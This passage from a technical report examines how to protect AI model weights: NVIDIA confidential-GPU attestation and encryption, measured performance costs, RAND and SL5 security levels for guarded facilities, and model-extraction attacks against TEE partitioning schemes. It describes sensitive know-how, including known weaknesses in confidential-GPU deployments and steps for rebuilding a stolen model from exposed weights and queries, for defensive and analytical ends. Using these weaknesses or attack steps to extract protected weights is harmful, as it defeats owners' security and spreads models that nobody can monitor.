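3. **Agree on keys.** The driver and the GPU carry out a key exchange, which gives both the same secret without sending it over the link. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100.
4. **Attest.** The processor signs a report on the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip during manufacture.
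5. **Check.** A verification service checks both signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. It also asks NVIDIA whether the GPU's certificates are still valid.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the owner's server sends the decryption key into the virtual machine.
7. **Load.** Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory. The driver encrypts them again with a key from step 3 and passes them through the bounce buffer, and the GPU decrypts them in its protected region.
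8. **Clear.** When the job ends, another reset wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the session keys.

The owner needs both reports. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running approved firmware, but it does not cover the program that will receive the key. That program could write the decrypted weights to a disk. The processor's report covers the program but not the GPU, so without the GPU's report the weights might end up in an unprotected accelerator.

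NVIDIA's driver also blocks work on the GPU until a "ready" flag is set, which is meant to show that attestation has finished. Users can set that flag by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2025), so an owner should rely on withholding the key rather than on the driver.

Running the model on a customer's own premises requires one more precaution. In the usual cloud arrangement, the tenant controls the virtual machine and wants protection from the cloud company. Here the customer fills both roles, and anyone who can log in to the virtual machine can copy the weights. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has full privileges over the GPU, so breaking into it also defeats the GPU's protection. The model's owner therefore has to supply a software image that has no login or debugging tools and only accepts prompts and returns answers. Attestation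 lets the owner confirm that the customer is running exactly this image. It also lets the owner detect a GPU started in NVIDIA's developer mode, which enables performance counters that confidential mode disables.

All of this holds only as long as nobody can forge either report.

### Which connections NVIDIA encrypts

The PCIe link between processor and GPU carries the weights once, at loading time, and prompts and answers after that. NVIDIA encrypts this traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. Gu and colleagues could not inspect the path that bulk data such as weights takes, because it runs through NVIDIA's proprietary software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, later counted calls to the encryption library while they moved 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the processor. The library decrypted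 8.44 gibibytes, so essentially all of the data had crossed the link encrypted. Weights travel in the opposite direction, but NVIDIA has no obvious reason to treat them differently.

Commands to the GPU cross the same link. NVIDIA encrypts their contents, but Gu and colleagues found that the surrounding metadata was unencrypted on the H100. An administrator could see when the driver issued commands and could reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing pointers. Large memory transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which reveals their size. The group reported these flaws to NVIDIA, but did not recover any weights through them.

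A model too large for one GPU also sends data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Here the two recent generations differ.

#### Hopper and Blackwell compared

The multi-GPU mode of Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) assigns all eight GPUs of a server, and the four switches between them, to one virtual machine. It encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic in plain text, for performance reasons according to Gu and colleagues. During inference, NVLink carries mostly activations rather than weights, but activations can also help a thief, which is why TEESlice masks them.

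A Hopper H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 40 billion weights at 16 bits, with no room left for anything else. The owner of a larger model has to either store the weights at lower precision or split the model across GPUs and accept that somebody with access to the NVLink hardware could read the traffic.

Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 and B300 have encryption hardware for NVLink, and up to eight of them can share one confidential virtual machine. This feature arrived some time after the chips, and NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still listed a limit of one B200 per virtual machine. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under version 590 of the driver. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory per B200, or about 1,460 GB for eight.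 That is more than enough for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which takes 810 GB, but too little for frontier weights of several terabytes.

A model can be spread over several servers, but confidential mode slows the traffic between them. It blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data must pass through the processor and its bounce buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a ceiling of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones.

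#### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

Published accounts conflict on whether confidential GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100 does not but that the B100, a Blackwell chip, does. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory on the B200, but their own list of the boundaries that confidential mode encrypts omits memory.

According to NVIDIA's documents, the H100 does not encrypt its memory, called HBM. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools. Among Blackwell GPUs, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The B200 entry in the same notes doesn't mention such encryption. The difference makes sense, because connections to separate memory chips are much easier to tap than connections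 inside a package. The omission does not prove that the B200's memory is unencrypted, but an owner planning a deployment should assume that it is until NVIDIA states otherwise.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Data between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct encrypted access planned |
| Commands to the GPU | Contents encrypted, some bookkeeping exposed | Encrypted; no comparable outside study of the bookkeeping |
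| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Not encrypted | No NVIDIA statement that it is encrypted |

The planned direct access would let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory without a bounce buffer. It needs support from both the processor and the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid wrote that it was not yet shipping on their system.

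### What the protection costs

In published measurements, confidential GPUs reduce throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by between zero and almost 40%. Most of this variation comes from differences in software and workload.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one rented Google Cloud H100 at a fixed rate of requests, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode cut Mistral 7B's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%, and Qwen3 30B's from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. They report larger gaps, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divided the difference by the lower, confidential figure. The average wait for the first token grew by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so an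 operator who sizes a system from tests at light load may buy too little hardware. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

Chrapek and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown on the same generation of GPU. Their confidential H100 lost between 4.4% and 7.5% of its throughput when running Llama 2 7B, and the loss shrank with larger inputs and more requests per batch.

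Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed tests, on a server with eight B200s. They kept the machine, disks and GPUs the same and changed only the confidential settings. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights but uses about 6 billion for each token. In two sessions of five repeats each, the model lost 2.8% and 3.6% of its performance on eight GPUs, and 1.5% on four. These runs had 32 simultaneous requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. NVIDIA's own test, on the newer B300 with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, showed losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in its article's headline, but only two of the fourteen settings reached that level.

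| Test | GPUs | Model and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | 1 H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | 1 H100 | Qwen3 30B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3 8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, adapted software | Median 1.2%, at worst 6.5% |
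| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5 397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Some of these testers stand to gain from low figures. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably sells confidential computing, though their paper does not describe its products. Wang, Waqas and Smith work at Anonym, a part of Mozilla. Chrapek's group is at ETH Zurich and received hardware and advice from Intel, which sells processors with TEEs. Asad and Grunseid also publish their unfavourable results, including the 39%, which makes the low figures easier to believe.

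Differences of one or two percentage points mean little because results can vary by more than that between runs. Asad and Grunseid's standard workload on eight GPUs lost 1.1% of its performance in one run and 4.8% in another. "About 3%" is a fair summary of their repeated tests, but "1 to 3%" suggests more precision than those tests have.

#### Why unmodified software loses a third

The GPU computes at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from its communication with the processor and with other GPUs.

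To produce a token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of small jobs, called kernels. Each submission goes through the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of 12.25. They then ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which makes about 185 submissions for each step. (A step produces one token for every request in the batch.) The expected delay is

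185 submissions × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds per step

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, almost exactly as predicted, and throughput fell by a third.

The remedy is a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernels so that the processor can submit them together. In an artificial test with 181 kernels per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when the kernels were submitted separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a single graph. The simple formula is less accurate here, predicting an extra 2.2 milliseconds for the separate submissions when the measured figure was 3.7. The number of submissions explains much of the delay, but probably not all of it.

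Another delay comes after each step, when the processor reads back the new tokens. Serving software normally does this while the GPU is already working on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the program waits for it, leaving the GPU idle. This is why SGLang, another common serving program, lost 34 to 39% with Qwen3 8B. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread fixes the problem. In one test, this and related changes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode.

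Asad and Grunseid summarize the single-GPU overhead after these changes as under 1%. That holds for the runs in which they varied only the number of requests, but across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median was 1.2% and the worst case 6.5%. They also tested the modified software with a 72-billion-parameter model and the unmodified software with an 8-billion-parameter one. A larger model takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay adds a smaller percentage to its running time. The improvement is real, but part of the fall from 39% to 1% may come from the change of model.

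Lost overlap and repeated submissions are also the most likely explanation for the results on the H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith used a single GPU, so encrypted NVLink cannot have caused their slowdown, and Chrapek and colleagues lost less than half as much performance on similar hardware. But Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, and the two groups used different processors, models and loads.

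#### What software cannot remove

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that no change to the serving software will eliminate. On four B200s, encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10 to 18% and made small transfers take four times as long. How much this matters depends on how often the GPUs have to exchange data.

Tensor parallelism, the usual way to spread a model over several GPUs, gives each GPU a slice of every large matrix, so the GPUs have to add up their partial results in every layer. While the model processes the prompt, it handles many tokens at once, and these exchanges delay the computation. The exchanges are small while it generates the answer, because each step adds only one token per request. The delay from the prompt is therefore a smaller share of the total time when answers are long, which is why the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers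 to a few percent with 2,048-token answers.

An operator can also reduce the traffic by using fewer GPUs. With MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight and lost half as much to encryption. The operator can also give each GPU whole parts of the model instead of slices. In a test with 256-token answers, a Qwen model split this way lost 11.1% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens but only 1.9% with prompts of about 32,000. Over the same range, the loss for MiniMax, with its attention step sliced across two GPUs, rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

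Training slows down more, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. On eight B200s, steps took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and 11% longer for a model of about 43 billion parameters with a structure like MiniMax's. At 8 bits, the first model's steps took 24% longer, because lower precision speeds up the arithmetic but not the communication. An owner who wants to fine-tune a model on a customer's private data should expect slowdowns like these rather than the 3%.

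#### Loading time and price

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second from processor to GPU in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. But each GPU has its own encrypted channel, so eight GPUs can load 810 GB in parallel. Each receives about 101 GB, which takes 10 to 29 seconds at these rates. The weights then stay in GPU memory, whereas a partitioned model sends data back and forth in every layer for every token.

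Price can matter more than these percentages. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of renting hardware to run Llama 2 7B and found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when handling few requests at once. The costs were about equal at 128 simultaneous requests. For a small model with light traffic, an owner may therefore be better off running the whole model in a CPU's TEE without a GPU, which also avoids the H100's unencrypted memory.

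### Which machines have it

NVIDIA lists confidential computing as a feature of its Hopper, Blackwell and newer Rubin data-centre hardware. Older data-centre GPUs such as the A100 do not support it. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain, which should have room for weights that do not fit in eight B200s. The measurements above cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

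Model owners can rent confidential H100s from Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that the speech-recognition company Deepgram does the same for its voice models. NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI developer runs and verifies dedicated machines itself, so it doesn't have to trust the company that provides them. These examples come from a vendor's product page. They show that companies are willing to deploy valuable models this way, but not that the protection withstands attack.

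Few GPUs outside the data centre support confidential computing. The RTX PRO 6000 is the only professional graphics card on NVIDIA's lists, and the August 2025 release notes name only its Server Edition, so the workstation card sold under the same name may not support it. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA sells for AI work, has a Blackwell GPU but no confidential mode, according to the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 also lack this mode.

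Phones generally have nothing comparable to confidential GPUs, apart from research prototypes that extend TrustZone's protection to the AI accelerator. The shortage that partitioning was meant to solve therefore persists on phones and many office computers.

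## The case for keeping the most valuable weights in guarded facilities

When a company runs its model on confidential GPUs in a customer's building, the customer has the machine, and only the secure hardware keeps the customer from getting the weights. On a stricter view, frontier weights should never be on hardware that an adversary possesses, no matter how well protected it is. A theft of weights is permanent, whoever holds the machine can work on it undisturbed, and the attacker may be a state.

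The fullest plan of this kind is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies. The draft would keep the weights of the most capable models in hardened rooms, on a network with no outside connections. RAND shares much of the reasoning but would allow frontier weights on customers' premises inside tamperproof devices, although in 2024 it knew of no such device for AI models.

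### Theft is permanent and the thief has time

A company can cancel a stolen password or revoke a stolen signing key, but it can't disable stolen weights, because a copy runs without any contact with its owner. The owner can't monitor how people use that copy, refuse dangerous requests or ban abusive users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of models they publish on purpose. An owner therefore can't rely on fixing security flaws after the first theft, as companies do with most software.

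An attacker who has the machine also has more time. Thiergart and colleagues borrow their building rules from US intelligence facilities, where guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open and within 15 if it is locked away. A burglar has to finish before the guards arrive, but a customer attacking a server in its own basement has no such deadline and can practise on identical hardware first. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 for an H100, a hundred practice GPUs would cost $3 million.

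RAND warns that someone with physical access can get around encryption by planting a device that captures the key when a legitimate user next unlocks the system. Attackers have also broken into secure chips by drilling, freezing memory so that it keeps its contents, and disturbing a chip's clock or voltage until it skips instructions. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations develop such skills, but that these include capable states.

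### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. It calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and a system at that level should stop attacks of that class and all weaker ones.

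| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Example | Matching level | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 | Access controls and logs |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 | Few central copies, software that prevents direct reading of weights |
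| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 | A fully isolated network or tamperproof devices, nobody ever alone with the system |

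The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an OC4 attack on a leading AI company would not be unusual. The budget for such an attack would cover the hundred practice GPUs.

The levels are rough guides, not a certification scheme. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 is enough against any attacker to the view that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND claims only that SL5 could "plausibly" stop most such operations, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

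### Secure hardware as one layer

None of this amounts to a rejection of confidential computing. The experts were close to unanimous that it was the right next step for protecting weights, and RAND made it a requirement of SL4. But RAND attached conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code, and that code must output nothing but the model's answers.

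In 2024, confidential GPUs failed the first condition and were barely ready for commercial use. They have since become more commercially ready, but Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that makers of commercial AI chips still don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. The usual NVIDIA arrangement also falls short of the second condition as written, because the owner's server keeps the decryption key and sends it in.

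Thiergart and colleagues add that, with the third, an attacker who controls the host machine might combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. They suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code verified as a whole.

More generally, RAND calls for several independent layers of defence, each of which holds even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In its own building, an owner can add guards, staff rules and limits on outgoing data to the secure hardware. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the building, the network and the staff, leaving the owner with only the hardware's own protection and a contract, and a contract is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. I think the main argument for guarded facilities is this loss of layers,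 more than any particular weakness of today's chips.

#### Custody and few copies

Every additional site gives a thief another place to try. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year and that the risks are independent. With one site the yearly risk is 2%. With 20 sites it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Real sites are not independent, because they share the same chips and software. This can increase the risk, since a method that works on one machine may work on all of them, and the attacker can choose the site with the weakest guard.

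This is a reason against placing the weights with cloud partners as well as with customers. At SL3, RAND calls for keeping weights on machines that no other organisation uses. At SL4, the owner's hardware needs at least a separate room. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4's requirements, though a specially arranged one might.

#### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large and answers are small, so an owner can cap the data leaving the building at a rate that lets answers out but would make copying the weights take years. RAND suggests enforcing the cap in hardware, for instance with a low-bandwidth cable, and gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example. For a model of one terabyte, that works out as:

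50 GB per year ≈ 1.6 kilobytes per second ≈ 400 tokens per second

An output cap of about 400 tokens per second (at about four bytes of text per token) would be too low for a popular public service, since a single H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model can produce over 1,400. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the full size or less, because a model still works reasonably well with its weights rounded to 4 bits and part of a model may be useful by itself. Assuming a tenth would lower the cap to about 40 tokens per second. An owner could run many separate installations, each with its own cap, but a thief inside several of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

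These figures help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. The limits suit a model used mainly inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the model is worth more for research than as a product. To save bandwidth, they propose removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer, or sending out only plans for experiments, which less capable models then carry out. Their draft bans external network connections, so a model under its full protection could not serve the public even from the owner's building.

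#### Staff controls

Guarding a building does little to stop theft by people who work there. RAND's experts estimated that a single OC5 operation would have a better than 80% chance of bribing someone at an ordinary technology company to provide useful help, and about the same chance of getting its own candidate hired. They estimated a 60 to 80% chance of successful bribery for OC3 and OC4 attackers.

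At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in the protected rooms at all times. They doubt that private background checks are enough against a state and think companies may need government help. A partner's technicians would give a state more people to try to recruit.

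### What laboratories have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this earlier policy tied required security measures to a model's capabilities and included a commitment to pause. The ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the policy's tiers of protection, at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, whom RAND's higher security levels are designed to stop.

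The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

Actual security appears to be well below SL5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of December 4 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Level 3 security should keep out criminals but not a determined state. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that a security start-up took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July and reached internal code, which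 is not the same as reaching weights.

If a state can already steal weights from the owner, keeping them away from a partner's well-protected GPUs may achieve little. The usual answer is that the owner's building needs better security too, and RAND points out that closing one route does not make up for leaving another open. Harjas goes further and argues that American laboratories should not advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. The advantage of keeping the weights in the owner's facility depends on the owner guarding them better than the partner would, which may not be the case.

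### Guarding weights does not stop imitation

A competitor can also train a surrogate on a model's answers without access to the facility that holds the weights. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models through millions of requests. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

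Research methods can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, whereas weights are a single digital object that an owner can isolate. Weights are therefore easier to guard, but guarding them protects less of a laboratory's lead than their value suggests. An owner can limit imitation somewhat by watching for suspicious queries and closing accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen exact copy.

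### Customers who need the model on site

The strongest objections come from customers who cannot use a distant data centre, such as hospitals and banks that must not share their data with the developer. Confidential computing would let some of them use a model that stays in the owner's facility, with attestation to check that the owner cannot read the data they send. The customer then bears the risk that the hardware's protection fails, which would expose its own data but not the frontier model. This does not help customers whose rules forbid data from leaving the building.

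Keeping frontier weights in guarded facilities also does not help a vehicle or robot that has to work without a connection. These machines must use a weaker model instead.

A customer who is refused may also turn to an open-weight model, whose weights are public. The frontier developer then loses the sale and any influence over how the customer uses AI. Misuse may also become harder to detect, since NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that local use limits monitoring. But the switch does not give a thief the frontier weights. The strength of the objection depends on how much better the frontier model is. If it is only slightly better, refusing the customer protects little that isn't already public. With a larger gap, the customer gives up a lot by switching, but the owner would also lose a lot in a theft.

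### Models that an owner can afford to lose

Developers can keep frontier weights in guarded facilities and still put other models on partners' servers, customers' premises and phones. RAND's recommendations exclude models whose weights are not critical to secure, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a published model. Thiergart and colleagues apply their strictest rules only to "covered models", those above a capability threshold the developer sets, and let lower-risk models run outside the most protected area.

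A developer could therefore sell a smaller model for customers to run on their own sites and keep its best model in a guarded facility. Partitioning or a confidential GPU would only have to make stealing the smaller model cost more than its weights are worth to a competitor. That is much easier than stopping a state with a billion dollars to spend.

However, a model's size is only a proxy for the harm it could do. RAND warns that much smaller models may one day have capabilities too dangerous to let spread, and that limits on outgoing data might then stop working because the weights would be small enough to get past them. To decide whether it could tolerate the theft of a model's weights, a developer has to test what the model can do before the weights leave the guarded facility.

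## Do findings on small vision models hold for billion-parameter models?

A developer who deploys a smaller model outside the guarded facility needs to know how much partitioning would protect it, but much of the evidence comes from image-recognition networks with roughly 12 to 144 million weights. The smallest Llama 3 model has more than 50 times as many weights as the largest of these. The main finding, that exposed weights help a thief who also has the public base model, should hold at any size, but the memory and speed figures do not hold for larger models.

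### The attack on five schemes

At the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Zhang and colleagues presented a study that sorted published partitioning schemes into five groups and tested one from each, set up as its designers recommended. DarkneTZ shielded only the final classification layer, Serdab the first four layers, Magnitude 1% of the weights, and Soter 20% of the layers. ShadowNet kept the non-linear steps in the TEE and disguised the convolution layers, which account for most of an image network's arithmetic.

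The main results cover three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on four datasets: UTKFace and three sets of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10).

The designers of DarkneTZ and Magnitude had tested their schemes against attackers without a public model to start from. Zhang's group gave the attacker one, because owners of private models usually start from a public model too. The attack then had three steps:

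1. **Find the ancestor.** The attacker works out the victim's architecture from the exposed part and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. **Copy what is exposed.** The attacker overwrites the public model's weights with the victim's wherever those are visible. The public weights stay in place of the ones hidden in the TEE. Against ShadowNet, the attacker first compares the disguised weights with the public ones to undo the disguise, which recovered 95% of them.
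3. **Repair the rest.** The attacker sends the victim a small number of queries and trains the combined model on the answers.

The table shows the accuracy of the resulting surrogates for one network and dataset, and the average over all 12 combinations. TEESlice, the group's own design, exposes only a public backbone.

| Protection | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline |
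|---|---|---|
| None | 81.63% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 4.28 |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 3.91 |
| Soter | 79.28% | 3.76 |
| TEESlice | 10.90% | 1.23 |
| Whole model in the TEE | 15.41% | 1.00 |

On average, ShadowNet did no better than no protection. Even DarkneTZ, which was the most protective of the five older schemes in the ResNet18 example, let the attacker cover 83% of the distance from the baseline to the unprotected model. Protection also varied widely by model and dataset. Against Soter, the attacker covered only 25% of that distance on AlexNet with UTKFace, which was Soter's best result, but 96% on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100.

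An owner might respond by moving more of the network into the TEE. In the extended study, Li and colleagues added two deeper networks and measured how much of the arithmetic the TEE would have to do to make theft as hard as it is with full shielding. Over 20 combinations, the average was 82% for schemes that shield the largest weights, 83% for the last layers, 94% for the first layers and 97% for randomly chosen ones. If a TEE is 30 times slower than a GPU, doing 82% of the work would take it about 25 times as long as the GPU would need for the whole network, so partitioning would save very little time.

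The averages also hide large differences between datasets. When the TEE shielded AlexNet's last layers, it had to do all the arithmetic for CIFAR-10 but only 39% for STL10. An owner would therefore have to attack each new model to find out how much of it to shield.

Li's group concluded that even the best result for the older schemes was much worse than full shielding. That is true on average but not in every case. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, Magnitude held the surrogate to 14.31%, close to the baseline of 12.07%, and on UTKFace it held the surrogate just below the baseline. But with the same network on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 74.68%. Magnitude can therefore work, but an owner can't use its designers' rule to predict when it will.

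### How far the language-model tests reach

Li and colleagues present TEESlice as suitable for large language models, but for the Vision Transformers they tested, they measured only the finished model's accuracy and the share of the arithmetic its private adapters required. They did not report any attempt to steal these models.

That share, about 0.09%, leaves out other work the TEE must do, such as the non-linear steps and the masking of activations. In the group's timed tests on image networks, data transfers and non-linear steps together took more than half the running time. The group had argued that ordinary attention is impractical to offload securely, but the description of its Vision Transformer tests doesn't mention replacing any attention steps. The 0.09% figure therefore shows that the private part can be small, but gives little indication of how fast the system would run.

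The group did attack BART on its three classification tasks. These were judging whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

| Surrogate's accuracy | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.55% | 85.05% | 66.79% |
| TEESlice | 50.92% | 68.64% | 46.93% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 50.92% | 68.87% | 48.38% |

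Each task has two possible answers, so the baselines for SST-2 and RTE are about what random guessing would achieve. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs share the same answer, so an attacker could score about 68% by always giving that answer. An attacker facing a fully shielded model therefore learned essentially nothing from the queries, and access to TEESlice's exposed backbone did not help. This supports the design, but only against an attacker who gets a few one-word answers. An attacker would learn much more from each query to a model that writes text, and the BART tests don't show whether TEESlice would still match full shielding in that case.

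A test on images offers some indirect evidence. Li's group increased the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 for four networks on CIFAR-100 and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. More informative answers might have a similar effect to more queries. If so, TEESlice would still match full shielding as attacks on full shielding became more successful. The group did not test this on generated text.

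The BART tests also left out the five older schemes, so they do not show how much DarkneTZ or Soter would leak when protecting a language model. The argument that they would leak has to rest on how the attack works.

#### Why size does not stop the leak

Suppose an owner fine-tunes a public model. In each layer, the private weights are

W_private = W_public + Δ

where Δ is what private training added. Anyone who can see W_private in a layer can subtract the public weights and get Δ exactly. For a layer inside the TEE, the attacker uses W_public and lacks only that layer's Δ. Nothing in this calculation depends on the size of the matrices.

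In the versions of Serdab and DarkneTZ that Li, Xie and colleagues adapted to Llama 2 7B, the TEE holds one of 32 layers, so the thief gets the owner's private changes to the other 31. Only an experiment can show how well the stolen copy performs, because that depends on how much the missing layer matters and how well the thief can make up for it with a few queries.

Masking stops an attacker from finding Δ by simple subtraction, but the attacker can still use the public model to help undo the mask. Zhang's group showed this for ShadowNet on image networks, and Wang, Dong and colleagues later showed it for other masks on BERT and GPT-2 models. Those models were also small, but they have the same kind of layers as larger language models. The attack requires a public ancestor, so these results do not apply to frontier weights trained from scratch.

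TEESlice may even benefit from larger models. An adapter of rank r (the width of its thin matrices) has 2r/n as many weights as the n by n matrix it is attached to. At rank 4, this share falls from about 1% at a width of 768 to 0.2% at 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B's attention matrices. A harder task may need a higher rank, but the private part should still be a small fraction of a large model. The difficulty is getting activations safely to and from the public part.

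### Memory and time at 8 billion weights

For the image networks, TEESlice used at most 64 MB of the roughly 93 MB available inside SGX. A language model protected by masking can exceed that limit with a single matrix. Saini and colleagues calculated the overhead for TransLinkGuard, whose TEE needs the product mV of each random mask m and a feed-forward matrix V to restore the GPU's result.

In Llama 3 8B, V has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, or about 58.7 million. It takes up 112 MB at two bytes per weight, but masking uses whole-number arithmetic, which needs four bytes per weight. V then takes up about 224 MB, too much for a phone's usual secure memory or the 128 MB of early SGX.

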